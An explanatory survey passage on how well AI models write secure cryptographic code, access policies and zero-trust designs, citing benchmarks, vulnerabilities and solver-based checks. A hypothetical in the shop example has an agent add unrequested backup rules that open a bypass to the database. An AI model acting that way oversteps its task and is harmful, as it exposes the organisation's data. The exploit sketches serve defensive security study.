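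Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, tested how securely two models write cryptographic code in Java. They gave GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, 12 kinds of task, including encrypting data, deriving a key from a password and opening a secure connection. Each task came in three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the right Java interface. The researchers used a scanner called CryptoGuard to check the valid programs for 13 known mistakes, including constant keys, predictable salts and missing certificate checks. One researcher also read every valid program.

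The table shows the share of valid programs with at least one of these mistakes.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| An instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages from the best automatic search of a security library | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| Passages that a researcher picked by hand | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| Descriptions of known mistakes only | 0% | 29.5% |

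The descriptions in the prompt came from the same list of mistakes that Lu and colleagues used for marking, so the zero in the last row shows only that GPT-5.5 can avoid errors the prompt describes. Its programs may still contain others. Also, 94.1% of the programs were valid, compared with 100% for several of the other searches.

The mistake rate varied widely between tasks. With only the task description, neither model made a detected mistake in public-key encryption or digital signatures, but every valid Llama program for key derivation, secure connections or certificate checks had a detected mistake. GPT-5.5 also did badly on key derivation, key storage and secure connections. These tasks require the programmer to make several security decisions that the request leaves out, such as how many times to hash a password.

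These figures are for first drafts. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, and neither model could compile or test anything. An agent that could run its code would repair many of the invalid programs, but it might not reduce the 36.6%, because a program with a constant salt compiles and runs without errors.

Elsayed and colleagues tested Rust code written by three older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. They used four prompts to request 240 programs that encrypt and decrypt with AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 compiled. They report that 57% of those had vulnerabilities, but this figure comes from 32 programs that crash when a cryptographic operation fails. An attacker might use such a crash to shut down a service, but it doesn't expose data. Two of the 56 had critical faults. One contained the key `an example very very secret key.` in its source code, and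 the other reused a nonce.

The program that reused a nonce encrypted the same text twice, once with an unencrypted header, so the XOR of its ciphertexts would reveal nothing new. The two authentication tags are the greater danger because they could help an attacker forge a message. The prompt had first asked the model to name the scheme's most critical security requirement and explain how to generate nonces safely. Four of the 60 programs written with that prompt compiled, compared with 21 of 60 for a plain request. Elsayed and colleagues found that most of the programs that failed called functions that don't exist.

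Two critical faults are too few to estimate how often they occur. The researchers also had the models give their most likely answer every time, so the ten programs for each setting were probably similar.

*CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of seven models, found high rates of vulnerable code with neutral prompts and only modest improvement when the prompt asked for security. That modest improvement is closer to Llama's results in Java than to GPT-5.5's, which suggests that how much a security instruction helps depends on the model.

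### An AI-written library that experts had reviewed

In March 2025, Cloudflare described a library for OAuth, the protocol that lets a user give one application access to an account on another. The company said that Claude had written most of it, and that security experts had reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. By May, the library had two published vulnerabilities.

When a user approves a request in OAuth, the server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code, which the application exchanges for an access token. The server has to check that the return address belongs to that application, or an attacker can receive the code instead. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the library checked the address when the application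 exchanged the code but not at the start, where the check matters more. If the server automatically approved applications the user had approved before, an attacker could have impersonated a user who visited a malicious website.

The other entry, OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), concerns PKCE, a defence against stolen authorization codes. The application sends the hash of a random secret with its first request and must reveal the secret to exchange the code for an access token. An attacker could make the library skip this check. Cloudflare fixed both faults in version 0.0.5, and OSV rates both as medium severity.

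According to the first entry, the library's author knew about the return-address check and thought about it a lot during the design, but forgot to make sure it was in the code. Neither entry establishes whether Claude or a person left it out. A review of every line missed the omission, but a test that requested an unregistered return address and expected a refusal would have caught it.

### Agents as reviewers

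Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer who maintains Go's cryptography code, wrote an implementation of ML-DSA in 2025 that rejected every valid signature. After half an hour of debugging, he gave the problem to Claude Code, a programming agent, running Opus 4.1. Valsorda reports in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* that the agent found the bug within minutes. His code extracted the high bits of a number twice during verification.

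Valsorda then restored two older bugs he had already fixed and tried the agent on them. One was a pair of wrong constants, which had taken him perhaps an hour or two to find. The other was a 32-bit value that should have been 32 bytes. The agent found both, but it stopped after the first while the tests were still failing, so he had to start a new session. He discloses that Anthropic had given him a few months of free access without asking him to write about it.

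The three successes are encouraging, but each bug made a test fail, unlike the silent faults described above. The tests gave the agent evidence that something was wrong and a way to check its fixes. Valsorda also threw away the agent's fix for the verification bug and wrote his own. He argues that he doesn't have to trust the agent if he uses it only to locate bugs.

Agents have also found bugs that no test had exposed. In CryptanalysisBench, most of the breaks at full strength exploited errors in reference programs, and MiniMax says its internal model found more than a dozen unreported errors in the same collection. The simplest is in DRS, a signature scheme from the first round of NIST's post-quantum process. The program that verifies signatures used `&` where it needed `&&`. In C, `&&` is true if both values are non-zero, while `&` compares them bit by bit. So `2 && 1` is true, but `2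 & 1` is 0 (false) because the numbers share no 1 bit. A condition that uses `&` by mistake can therefore fail to trigger.

MiniMax's model used the typo to forge DRS signatures from the public key alone, in 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. In LAC-128, an encryption scheme that reached the second round, it found that when a ciphertext was invalid, the program computed the key using whatever was in memory instead of the ciphertext, which broke the scheme's chosen-ciphertext security. In RQC-128, the way the program drew its random numbers leaked enough information to decrypt a message in 0.41 seconds. MiniMax reported these results itself, and they concern reference programs, not software in daily use. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries, which protect real traffic.

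Sometimes a reviewer has only the compiled program. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 432 small compiled programs, which covered 48 ciphers, three insecure ways of storing a key and three levels of difficulty. The hardest programs also disguised the constants that identify a cipher. An agent had to name the cipher, extract the key, rewrite the program in Python and recover a secret input, with 25 points for each task.

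GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 64 points and finding 59% of the secret inputs, counting the best of three attempts. A team of three human experts, who had up to two hours per program and could look up published code, scored 92. The experts worked only on 48 programs from the hardest level, while GPT-5.4's average includes easier ones, so the experts' lead is probably larger than it appears.

The models often mistook an unfamiliar cipher for a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES 306 times and GPT-5.2 181 times, often for ciphers with a similar structure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models overcommitting to an answer once they recognise the rough design. A reviewer can easily check for this error by running standard AES with the same key and input and seeing whether the results match.

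### Which check catches which fault

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs) | Wrong arithmetic, constants and lengths | Timing, weak randomness, nonce reuse |
| Differential testing (two programs, same inputs) | Disagreements on inputs nobody thought to test | Mistakes that both programs share |
| Constant-time analysis | Branches and memory accesses that depend on a secret | Wrong results, nonce reuse, sometimes slow divisions |
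| Scanners for known misuse | Familiar patterns, such as a key in the source code | Unusual variants |
| Verified libraries | Code that departs from its formal specification | A wrong specification, or misuse by the calling program |

Test vectors would have caught all three of Valsorda's bugs, but they can't show whether a program normally chooses good random values, because they fix every random value to make the output repeatable. They expose skipped validation only if they include invalid inputs. In NIST's competitions, the designers' reference program usually generates the official vectors, so a bug in that program can end up in the expected answers.

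Differential testing can catch errors that test vectors miss, as the division code in Trail of Bits' post shows. One of the code's two precomputed reciprocals is 2⁴⁵, which is correct for a divisor of 524,288, but the divisor is 523,776. Later steps correct the result for numbers below about 8.4 million, the only ones ML-DSA needs, so test vectors would pass. For 4,000,000,000, the function as published returns a quotient of 7,631 instead of 7,636. Comparing it with ordinary division on random 32-bit numbers would reveal the error almost immediately. An agent that copied the function into another program could cause a fault there. Differential testing is weaker when the same model wrote both programs.

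*Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) cites several tools for finding timing leaks. One of them, ctgrind, marks the secret as uninitialised memory and runs the program under Valgrind, a memory checker, which reports any branch or memory access that depends on the secret. It checks only the code that runs during the test, and in its basic form it does not flag divisions that depend on the secret. Binsec/Rel analyses the compiled program, so it can find leaks that the compiler introduced.

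General-purpose scanners did poorly on the Rust programs. CodeQL, a widely used one, missed both critical faults and raised two false alarms about an array of zeros that the next line overwrote with random bytes. A scanner that Elsayed and colleagues built for cryptographic code found both faults. In a separate test, it caught 14 of 18 known mistakes with no false alarms. Programmers also misuse cryptographic functions in ways that scanners aren't designed to detect. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025) collected such misuses by manually examining 2,728 calls to these functions in real apps.

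Verified libraries come with a machine-checked proof that the code matches a specification, so an agent that calls one avoids many of these faults. But Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports two places where the ML-DSA code in libcrux, a partly verified library, departs from NIST's standard. It also reports a false assumption about what certain processor instructions do, which invalidates the proofs that rely on it. The same firm had already published eight vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, including three in code documented as verified.

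Even a bug-free encryption library will encrypt two messages with the same nonce if the calling program supplies it twice. A tester can log every nonce during a run and look for repeats, but a log of one run won't show that a counter resets to zero when the server restarts. It is safer to give the agent an encryption function that generates a fresh nonce for each message and doesn't accept one from the caller.

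## Can an agent write correct access policies for zero trust?

An access policy, like a cryptographic library, can run without errors and still be insecure. In tests from 2026, the strongest models nearly always wrote valid policies, but many allowed requests that the requirements ruled out. A solver can find such a request if someone has first stated exactly what the policy should allow.

### How a sentence becomes a rule

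Suppose the owner of a folder called project-data wants analysts to be able to read the files in it. A rule for this has to specify who may act, what they may do, and which resource they may do it to. Many rules also have a condition, such as the time of day or the state of the device. Here is the owner's request in three policy languages:

| Language | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cedar | `permit (principal in Role::"Analyst", action == Action::"read", resource in Folder::"project-data");` |
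| Rego | `allow if { input.role == "analyst"; input.action == "read"; startswith(input.file, "project-data/") }` |
| AWS IAM | `{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject", "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::project-data/*"}` |

IAM is the system that controls access in Amazon's cloud. The IAM rule doesn't mention analysts because an administrator attaches it to their role. The `*` stands for any sequence of characters.

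Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. A Cedar policy normally comes with a schema, which lists the types of user and resource, their attributes and the possible actions. A validator rejects any policy that refers to something outside the schema.

Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent, has no equivalent schema, and the programmer has to add the line `default allow := false`. Without that line, the policy returns `undefined` instead of `false` for a request that matches no rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, warn that this can silently grant access, depending on how the enforcement point treats an undefined answer.

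### The permit set and the wildcard

A policy's permit set is the set of all requests it allows. Two policies are equivalent if they have the same permit set, even if their rules look different.

Suppose an agent writes the IAM rule with `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. The policy compiles, and the analysts can read everything they need, so nobody complains. To check the rule, a solver compares its permit set with the boundary that the owner asked for. It does two searches:

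1. It looks for a file name that starts with `project-` but not with `project-data/`. One answer is `project-payroll/salaries.csv`. The policy allows this request and the owner's boundary does not, so the agent's permit set isn't included in the boundary.
2. It looks for a file name that starts with `project-data/` but not with `project-`. No such name can exist, so the policy allows everything the owner asked for.

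The rule is therefore too permissive. If the agent corrects it to `project-data/*`, neither search has an answer. Each permit set then includes the other, so the two sets are equal.

A list of test requests gives much weaker assurance than a solver that finds no answer, because the solver covers every possible file name and the tests cover only those on the list. A tester might check that analysts can open `project-data/march.csv` but not `finance/march.csv`. The pattern `project-*` passes both tests, but it also lets analysts open `project-payroll/salaries.csv`. If the tester adds that file to the list, the agent might respond with `project-data*`, leaving out the slash. All three tests now pass, but analysts can still read everything in `project-data-backup/`.

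Conditions make mistakes in a policy harder to find. A policy with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations to test, and a mistake may affect only a few of them.

Vatsa and colleagues use a symbolic compiler for Cedar that turns these comparisons into formulas for an SMT solver. They cite Zelkova as an earlier tool that does the same kind of analysis on AWS policies. The method depends on the policy language being simple enough for a solver to decide whether a policy meets a requirement. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) explain in *RAISE* that its designers deliberately made Cedar less powerful than a general programming language for this reason.

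### An exception that lifts the wrong restriction

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a mistake that is harder to see than a wildcard. At one company, only finance managers may issue payments, and never outside business hours. The invoice must also be approved, but the company waives this for requests from its own network. A model might write one rule for the normal case and one for the exception:

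- Allow the payment if the requester is a finance manager, it is business hours and the invoice is approved.
- Allow the payment if the requester is a finance manager on the corporate network.

The second rule leaves out business hours, although each rule looks reasonable. The four yes-or-no conditions combine in 16 ways, of which the company wants to allow three and these rules allow five. The extra two let a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight, whether or not anyone has approved the invoice. A solver would find one of them if asked for a request that the policy allows outside business hours. A third rule that forbids all payments outside business hours would fix the policy.

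Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 requirements, many with exceptions like this one, and had them write one policy for each. A solver then compared each policy with upper limits on the access it could allow and with the permissions it had to grant. Two of the models were small open ones the researchers had trained for the task.

| Model | Valid Cedar | Met the whole plan | Upper limits broken | Required access refused |
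|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 99.2% | 46.9% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 99.7% | 48.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |

The second column makes the individual rules look worse than they were, because plans in the dataset have between seven and eight checks on average and one failed check fails the whole plan. GPT-6 Astra passed about 71% of the checks in an average plan. But breaking one upper limit on access may be enough to let an attacker in, and all four models broke upper limits more often than they refused required access. Users report missing access because they can't do their work, but they have little reason to report access they don't need.

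Vatsa and colleagues (2025) found much higher rates in a round-trip test, in which a model describes an existing policy in English and then a model rebuilds the policy from that description. The rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals in 45.8% of cases for models without a reasoning step and 93.7% for reasoning models. A description based on a finished policy probably contains most of the details a model needs, while a real owner's description often leaves some out.

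The low scores in RAISE may be partly due to mistakes in the answer key. An automated system running GPT-5.5 generated the plans, and people reviewed only a sample of them. Some policies may have failed because they followed a different but reasonable reading of the requirement. So neither 93.7% nor 33.6% is a reliable estimate of how often a model would succeed with a real organisation's requirements.

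### Training a model on the solver's answers

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned the two open models on 4,386 requirements paired with verified policies. The smaller model's success rate rose from 2.7% to 42.9%, and nearly all the policies it wrote were now valid. Another pass over the same examples brought no improvement.

The next method, reinforcement learning, barely helped. The model wrote eight policies for each requirement and earned a reward for every one that met the whole plan. For more than a third of the requirements, all eight of the smaller model's attempts failed, so it had no successful attempt to learn from.

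The method that worked, RAISE-OC, uses the solver's explanations of those failures. It picks up to four of the checks that attempts failed most often. For each one, it shows the model a description of the failure and, if the solver found one, a counterexample. The model then writes new policies with this hint, and training teaches it to produce the successful ones without the hint. The smaller model rose to 46.9%, meeting 15 more of the 375 requirements. The larger one rose from 46.4% to 48.0%, meeting six more. The researchers trained each version only once, so a gain of six could easily be chance.

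The solver's answers helped much more when the model could use them to correct a policy it had just written. After one round of this feedback, the fine-tuned smaller model's score rose from 42.9% to 64.0%. When the model was told only that its policy had failed, it reached 45.3%, so most of the improvement came from the content of the feedback rather than the second try. But to use this kind of repair, an organisation would have to write a plan for every new policy.

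The trained models also had an advantage over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 because the same system generated the plans for training and testing. The trained models may have learned how that system interprets ambiguous sentences. On CedarBench, a separate set of 221 tasks, the trained models scored 43.4% and 52.5%, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the two frontier models on it.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned smaller model on a single made-up organisation with a fixed schema and changing rules. It solved 7.8% of the test cases. After training on 1,024 verified cases from that organisation, it solved 243 of 256 (94.9%). A second version, which also received the plan for each case, solved 248. A real organisation would need about a thousand correct examples to repeat either result.

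### Rego policies, which the researchers could only test

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tried to improve Rego policies by splitting each sentence into parts before generating code. Their system extracts the decision (allow or deny), subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. It compares these with a list of values the organisation uses, generates the rule, and sends compiler and style errors back to the model for up to three rounds of correction. Two further checks look for specific words. For example, if the sentence contains "their own records" and the rule doesn't compare the owner with the requester, the system prompts for a correction.

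For 50.3% of 372 sentences, this system produced a policy that compiled and passed all the other automatic checks. The same model with a single prompt did so for only 15.3%, mostly because it returned no policy for 295 of the sentences. On the 77 sentences that both methods attempted, the gap was smaller, with 90.9% for the system and 74.0% for the single prompt.

The single-prompt policies also had faults that a compiler can't detect. For five of eight sentences that prohibited something, the model wrote a policy without a working `deny` rule. Such a policy refuses everything by default, so it may look safe by itself, but nothing blocks the prohibited action if another rule allows it. The model also left out the ownership condition in three of five cases and the status condition, such as "pending", in four of nine. The structured system missed one `deny` rule and none of the conditions.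 These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they show which faults to look for in a review.

The tests in this study also have a weakness because the system derives them from the same six parts as the policy. If the system reads "the assigned nurse" as "any nurse", both the policy and its tests will contain the mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two steps for this reason.

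*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses different models to write the policy and the tests. It also needs no written requirements. The system searches a program's code, comments and documentation for signs of who should have access, and one model writes a policy from the results. If the policy language's validator rejects the policy, the model uses the error message to repair it. A different model then reads the same material and writes test requests, each with an expected answer.

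The researchers ran Reparo on 228 public software projects. After repair, between 99% and 100% of the policies were valid. The table shows how often the policies' decisions matched the expected answers. It also shows how many of the 130 tests sampled for each language were judged correct by two human reviewers. OpenFGA is a language that derives access from relationships, such as owning a file or belonging to a team.

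| Language | Projects | Decisions that matched | Sampled tests judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 75 | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 53 | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 100 | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of conditions behind each decision. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

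For Rego, the policy and the tests disagreed in roughly 20 to 24% of cases. About 8.5% of the sampled tests were faulty, so bad tests can explain only part of the disagreement. Agreement doesn't prove the policy is correct, because two models can misread the same comment in the same way. Reparo rechecks the expected answer when a test disagrees with the policy, so a shared mistake is less likely to be rechecked. Even the combined tests from both test-writing models left about 27 to 34% of the conditions in the Rego policies untested.

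The study also shows that an owner's intentions can be scattered across code, comments and documentation. In 12 Cedar projects, policies based on all three matched 91.9% of the expected decisions, compared with 63.8% for code alone and 57.9% for documentation alone. In one bookshop program, the documentation states that publishers can view their own books, and the code shows that a book's owner is its publisher. A comment adds an exception that gives one publisher access to someone else's book, which a model that reads only the documentation would miss.

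### AutoCedar, step by step

Reparo infers what the owner wanted, whereas AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, requires someone to approve a statement of what the owner wants before the model writes the policy. Their main example is again the musician's album. Besides the rule for band members, the requirements let the producer download any track and forbid anyone to download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released, and the app should refuse all other requests.

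1. **Schema.** A model proposes the vocabulary one item at a time, and a reviewer approves or rejects each item. The reviewer can be a person or another model. In the published run, Claude Haiku 5.5 linked every track to its album, the album to a band, and the band to a list of its members. This avoids the mistake of letting in members of any band.
2. **Intent map.** The model lists the separate ways in which a request can qualify and the restrictions that apply to all of them. "The producer may also download" could mean that being the producer is enough, or that a band member must also be the producer. The map records the first reading. It also records whether the list is complete, and AutoCedar asks the reviewer if the requirements don't say.
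3. **Conditions.** The model translates each sentence into a small Cedar condition. The solver rejects any condition that can never be true, that is always true or that can cause an error. The reviewer then sees the rest in plain English next to the original sentences.
4. **Floors and ceilings.** An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into limits. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, such as downloads by the album's band members of tracks that aren't under embargo. A ceiling is a set that the policy must stay inside. If the list in the intent map is complete, the ceiling for an action is simply all its floors together, so only one permit set is correct. If the list is incomplete, the policy may allow or refuse the requests that lie between the floors and the ceiling.
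5. **Policy and repair packets.** The model writes the full policy, and the solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, AutoCedar sends the model a repair packet, which names the check, states whether to tighten or loosen the policy, and includes any counterexample. The model can't change the floors or ceilings. If it still fails after 20 attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

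The first policy in this run passed all its checks. To demonstrate a failure, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the repair packet included an instruction for the model to tighten the policy.

GPT-5.5 met the plan more often when its feedback stated the direction of the repair. On 100 tasks with a fixed schema and plan, it met the plan 84 times in a single attempt, 94 times when it could keep trying with the solver's raw output, and 100 times with repair packets. On all 221 tasks in CedarBench, both GPT-5.5 and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually met every plan, for an average of less than five cents per task.

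In those tests, the model received a finished plan. Vatsa and colleagues also tested whether AutoCedar could build a good plan itself. They compared it with direct generation from a prompt, using GPT-6-Luna for both. In the first test, both methods received a schema and had to match a reference policy that a program had compiled separately. In the second, each method wrote its own schema from real requirements for a course-registration system, a conference-management system and a health-records system.

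| Measure | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference (of 200) | 132 | 178 |
| Requests that the schema could express (of 316) | 253 | 270 |
| Requests decided correctly (of 316) | 109 | 268 |

Of the 22 policies that AutoCedar got wrong or didn't deliver, three came from runs that never finished. The other 19 fully met their plans, so the solver worked correctly and the errors were in the plans. In 17 of those plans, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference policy refuses, so any policy that met the plan granted too much access.

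### The error moves to the statement of intent

Once the reviewer has approved the conditions, AutoCedar hardly needs a model to write the policy. Vatsa and colleagues point out that a program could combine the floors into a policy that passes every check AutoCedar calculates. The hard decisions all come in the first three steps, where the system turns English into a schema, a map and a set of conditions. A solver can catch contradictions among these, but it has no reference to check them against.

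In the musician's album example, the approved condition for the sentence about the producer only checked whether the user was a producer, so someone who produced a different album could download her tracks. This is the same kind of mistake as letting in members of any band, yet the policy passed all seven checks in its plan. Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how a reviewer could correct it later. AutoCedar would then send only the sentence about the producer back to the model and keep the other approvals.

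A plan can also have gaps, because AutoCedar checks only the actions that the requirements mention. If the musician's requirements don't mention deleting tracks and the model adds a rule that lets fans delete them, no check will fail, and a reviewer who relies on the checks won't know about the rule. The model would have to add it without being asked, since Cedar refuses deletion by default.

Researchers can disagree about whether a wider permit set is an error. In one photo-sharing program, the developers' policy let a single named user view an album called DoePublicPhotos, while Reparo's policy let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues present this as an improvement because it replaces a hard-coded name with a general rule, and the policy passed every test. The album's name suggests they may be right, but if the developers wanted only that user to see the album, the new policy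 has exposed it to everyone with an account.

A solver also won't flag a rule that conflicts with zero trust. The invoice plan in RAISE requires the policy to waive approval for anyone on the corporate network who meets the other conditions. Zero trust assumes that an attacker may already be on that network, so a security architect would probably question this exception, but a policy without it would fail the check.

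### Who can review the statement?

The musician knows who should have access to her tracks, but she probably can't read Cedar. An engineer can read the policy's conditions but may not know that the app has other producers. A model reviewing the policy has only the written requirements, so it can't supply a fact that she left out.

AutoCedar shows each condition in plain English to help the reviewer check it, but "the user is a producer" looks close enough to the original sentence that a busy reviewer might approve it. A concrete question such as "Can someone who produced a different album download this one?" would be easier to answer. Given two readings of the sentence, a solver can find such a case by searching for a request that one reading allows and the other refuses. The second reading could come from another model, but if both models made the same assumption, the solver would find no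 difference to show the reviewer.

When an existing system's policy changes, the solver can search for requests that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, and the owner can decide whether each one is acceptable. This would reveal the switch from `project-data/*` to `project-*` even if nobody had written down a boundary, but it wouldn't reveal overly broad access that the old policy already allowed.

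There is little evidence yet on how well people do this work. Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 participants a series of access requests with extracts from two unlabelled policies, and asked which policy handled each request better. Participants chose AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers. This suggests that people can compare policies when they are given a specific request. It doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong condition among dozens of correct ones, and the researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

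The owner also can't check everything alone. In the invoice policy, the application sends the policy engine a value indicating whether it is business hours, and the solver doesn't check that value. If the application uses the wrong time zone, a policy that passes every check will still allow payments at night. An engineer has to trace each such value to its source, while the owner decides which requests the policy should allow.

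## Can an agent design a whole zero-trust architecture?

Even if every access policy in an organisation is correct, an attacker may still reach the payroll database, because a policy controls only the requests that reach a policy engine. The designer of the whole architecture has to make sure that no connection bypasses the engine. An agent can draft such a design, and a program can check parts of it. But it isn't clear that anyone has tested an agent on a complete zero-trust design, so there is no known success rate to compare with those for individual policies.

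### What goes into the design

Three US government documents serve as the standard here. Rose and colleagues define the components and the principles. Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describe 19 versions that NIST built in a laboratory with products from 24 technology companies. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, grades an organisation's progress. A design based on them has at least six parts:

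- **An inventory** of machines, applications, data and accounts, and of the connections between them. Borchert and colleagues put this first because the architecture probably won't protect a resource that nobody has listed.
- **Sources of identity**, both for people and for programs that make requests themselves, such as a nightly backup.
- **The position of the decision and enforcement points.** Rose and colleagues compare an enforcement point to airport security, beyond which everyone counts as trusted. It can't control what happens behind it, so it should sit as close to the resource as possible.
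- **Network segments.** Critical resources get a segment of their own, and less valuable ones can share.
- **The order of migration.** A purchasing system with a known group of users is a better start than email, which everyone needs. At first the new system should let most requests through and record which ones its rules would have refused, since few sets of rules are complete at the first attempt.
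- **A fallback** for when the decision point is down. Nothing can connect without its permission, so an outage could stop the whole organisation. Running copies in several places reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

CISA's model covers five areas (identity, devices, networks, applications and data) and has four stages, from "traditional" to "optimal". Access is permanent and reviewed periodically at the lowest stage. At the highest, an automated system grants access just in time for a single action. An agent could grade its own draft against this scale, but a high grade wouldn't show that the design suits the organisation. CISA offers the model as a general guide that doesn't cover how much risk to accept, and makes no recommendations on using AI in zero trust.

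A plan can satisfy all three documents and still fail because the products don't work together. In two of NIST's first builds, the system checked the user and the user's device, but nothing checked the machine that held the data. In a later build, Forescout's software could read from Microsoft's device manager that a laptop broke the rules, but it couldn't send its own findings back. An agent that showed findings flowing both ways would have produced a convincing diagram of something these products couldn't do, and someone would have had to connect them to discover the error.

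### A shop with three tiers

Suppose a company runs an online shop. The web server shows pages to customers, the order service applies the shop's rules, and the data service sends queries to the database. Administrators manage all four machines through a gateway. The company wants to allow these flows and refuse all others:

| From | To | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Web server | Browse and buy | Encrypted connection |
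| Web server | Order service | Place and view orders | Web server's certificate |
| Order service | Data service | Read and change orders | Order service's certificate |
| Data service | Database | Run queries | Data service's certificate |
| Administrator's laptop | Admin gateway | Start a management session | Login with a second factor, patched laptop |
| Admin gateway | Any of the four machines | Repairs and updates | One machine per session, one hour at most |

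Each row connects specific services for a specific purpose. This fits the interpretation in *Zero Trust Maturity Model Version 2* from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. Under that interpretation, network boundaries go around individual applications or services instead of whole systems.

The company asks an agent to complete the design. The agent notices that nothing makes backups, so it adds a backup service and two rules:

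- The web server, order service and data service may send their files to the backup service.
- The backup service may log in to the database at any time to copy it.

A busy reviewer could easily approve this invented proposal, because the shop needs backups and a permanent login keeps the nightly job from failing overnight. But together the two rules open a route from the web server to the database that bypasses the data service and the admin gateway. An attacker who takes over the web server can attack the backup service through the connection meant for files, then use that service's login to read every order.

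### Finding the bypass

A reachability analyser is a program that treats machines as points on a map and allowed flows as arrows between them. It can check whether every route from the customers to the database passes through the data service or the admin gateway:

1. It deletes the data service and the admin gateway from the map.
2. It starts at the customers and marks every machine that an arrow leads to. It then follows the arrows from those machines, and continues until there is nothing new to mark.
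3. If it has marked the database, there is a way around, and the arrows it followed show the route.

With the company's original table, the search marks only the web server and the order service, but with the agent's two rules it also marks the backup service and the database. The search follows every arrow, so if it finds no route, the map contains none. To use a route, an attacker would have to take over each machine along the way. But zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside, so the company should treat the route as a fault.

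The agent might respond by replacing the permanent login with one that the policy decision point issues each night and that expires after 30 minutes. This moves the backup from CISA's lowest stage towards its highest, and the login now works for only 1/48 of the day. But an attacker who controls the backup service can still wait until night and use the same route.

He may not even have to wait, because the backup service holds last night's copy of the database. The analyser would miss this if the company had listed only the database, and not the copy, as something to protect. A better repair is a separate backup service for the database that accepts no connections from the three application tiers. The search then reaches neither the database nor the copy.

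### Questions that an analyser can't settle

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a customer reach the database or a listed copy by another route? | Reachability analyser |
| Is there an enforcement point in front of every listed resource? | Reachability analyser |
| Does any administrator session last longer than an hour? | Configuration analyser, which reads the settings |
| Do the enforcement points refuse requests when the decision point is down? | Configuration analyser, then a trial shutdown |
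| Is the inventory complete? | Traffic monitoring and staff who know the systems, without proof |
| Is a business exception worth the risk? | The resource's owner |
| How far should the design trust the identity provider? | A security architect |

An analyser's proof applies to the map, which may leave out machines. Rose and colleagues accept that a complete census may be impossible, partly because of "shadow IT", equipment that the organisation owns but doesn't manage like the rest. Monitoring tools can find machines by their traffic, but a month of monitoring would miss a server that runs only for the annual accounts. The tools also record traffic that shouldn't exist, so if an attacker is already copying files, an agent that turns observed traffic into rules will permit the copying. Borchert and colleagues therefore want the security team to decide which observed flows to allow.

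The rules may also be scattered. NIST's builds often had several decision points, each with rules in a different product and no shared view of the risks. An analyser that reads only the firewall's rules would detect that the backup service can connect to the database but would miss that the service's login never expires. The guide recommends recording where each rule is configured, and an agent could help with that.

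Tests on the running system can reveal some of what is missing from the map. Borchert and colleagues suggest varying where the resource is, where the request comes from, whether the requester is authorised, whether the organisation manages the device, and whether the device complies with the rules. With two options each, these five conditions give 32 combinations. They also recommend testing requests between services, which matters in the shop because its backup involves no employee.

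The fallback requires a business decision. If the enforcement points refuse every request while the decision point is down, attackers stay out, but the shop closes and the administrators can't get in to repair the fault. An emergency account that works without the decision point would let the administrators in, but it is also another bypass. An analyser can list what the account could reach, but the company has to decide whether it would rather risk a longer outage or a stolen emergency password.

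The identity provider is the service that confirms who a user is. An attacker who controls it can log in as an administrator without breaking any access rule. In the shop, the analyser would show that a false administrator can reach all four machines, but it can't estimate how likely that is. Requiring a patched laptop helps only if a system the attacker doesn't control confirms that the laptop is patched. The design still has to trust whichever systems it relies on for these checks.

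### Agents as the decision point

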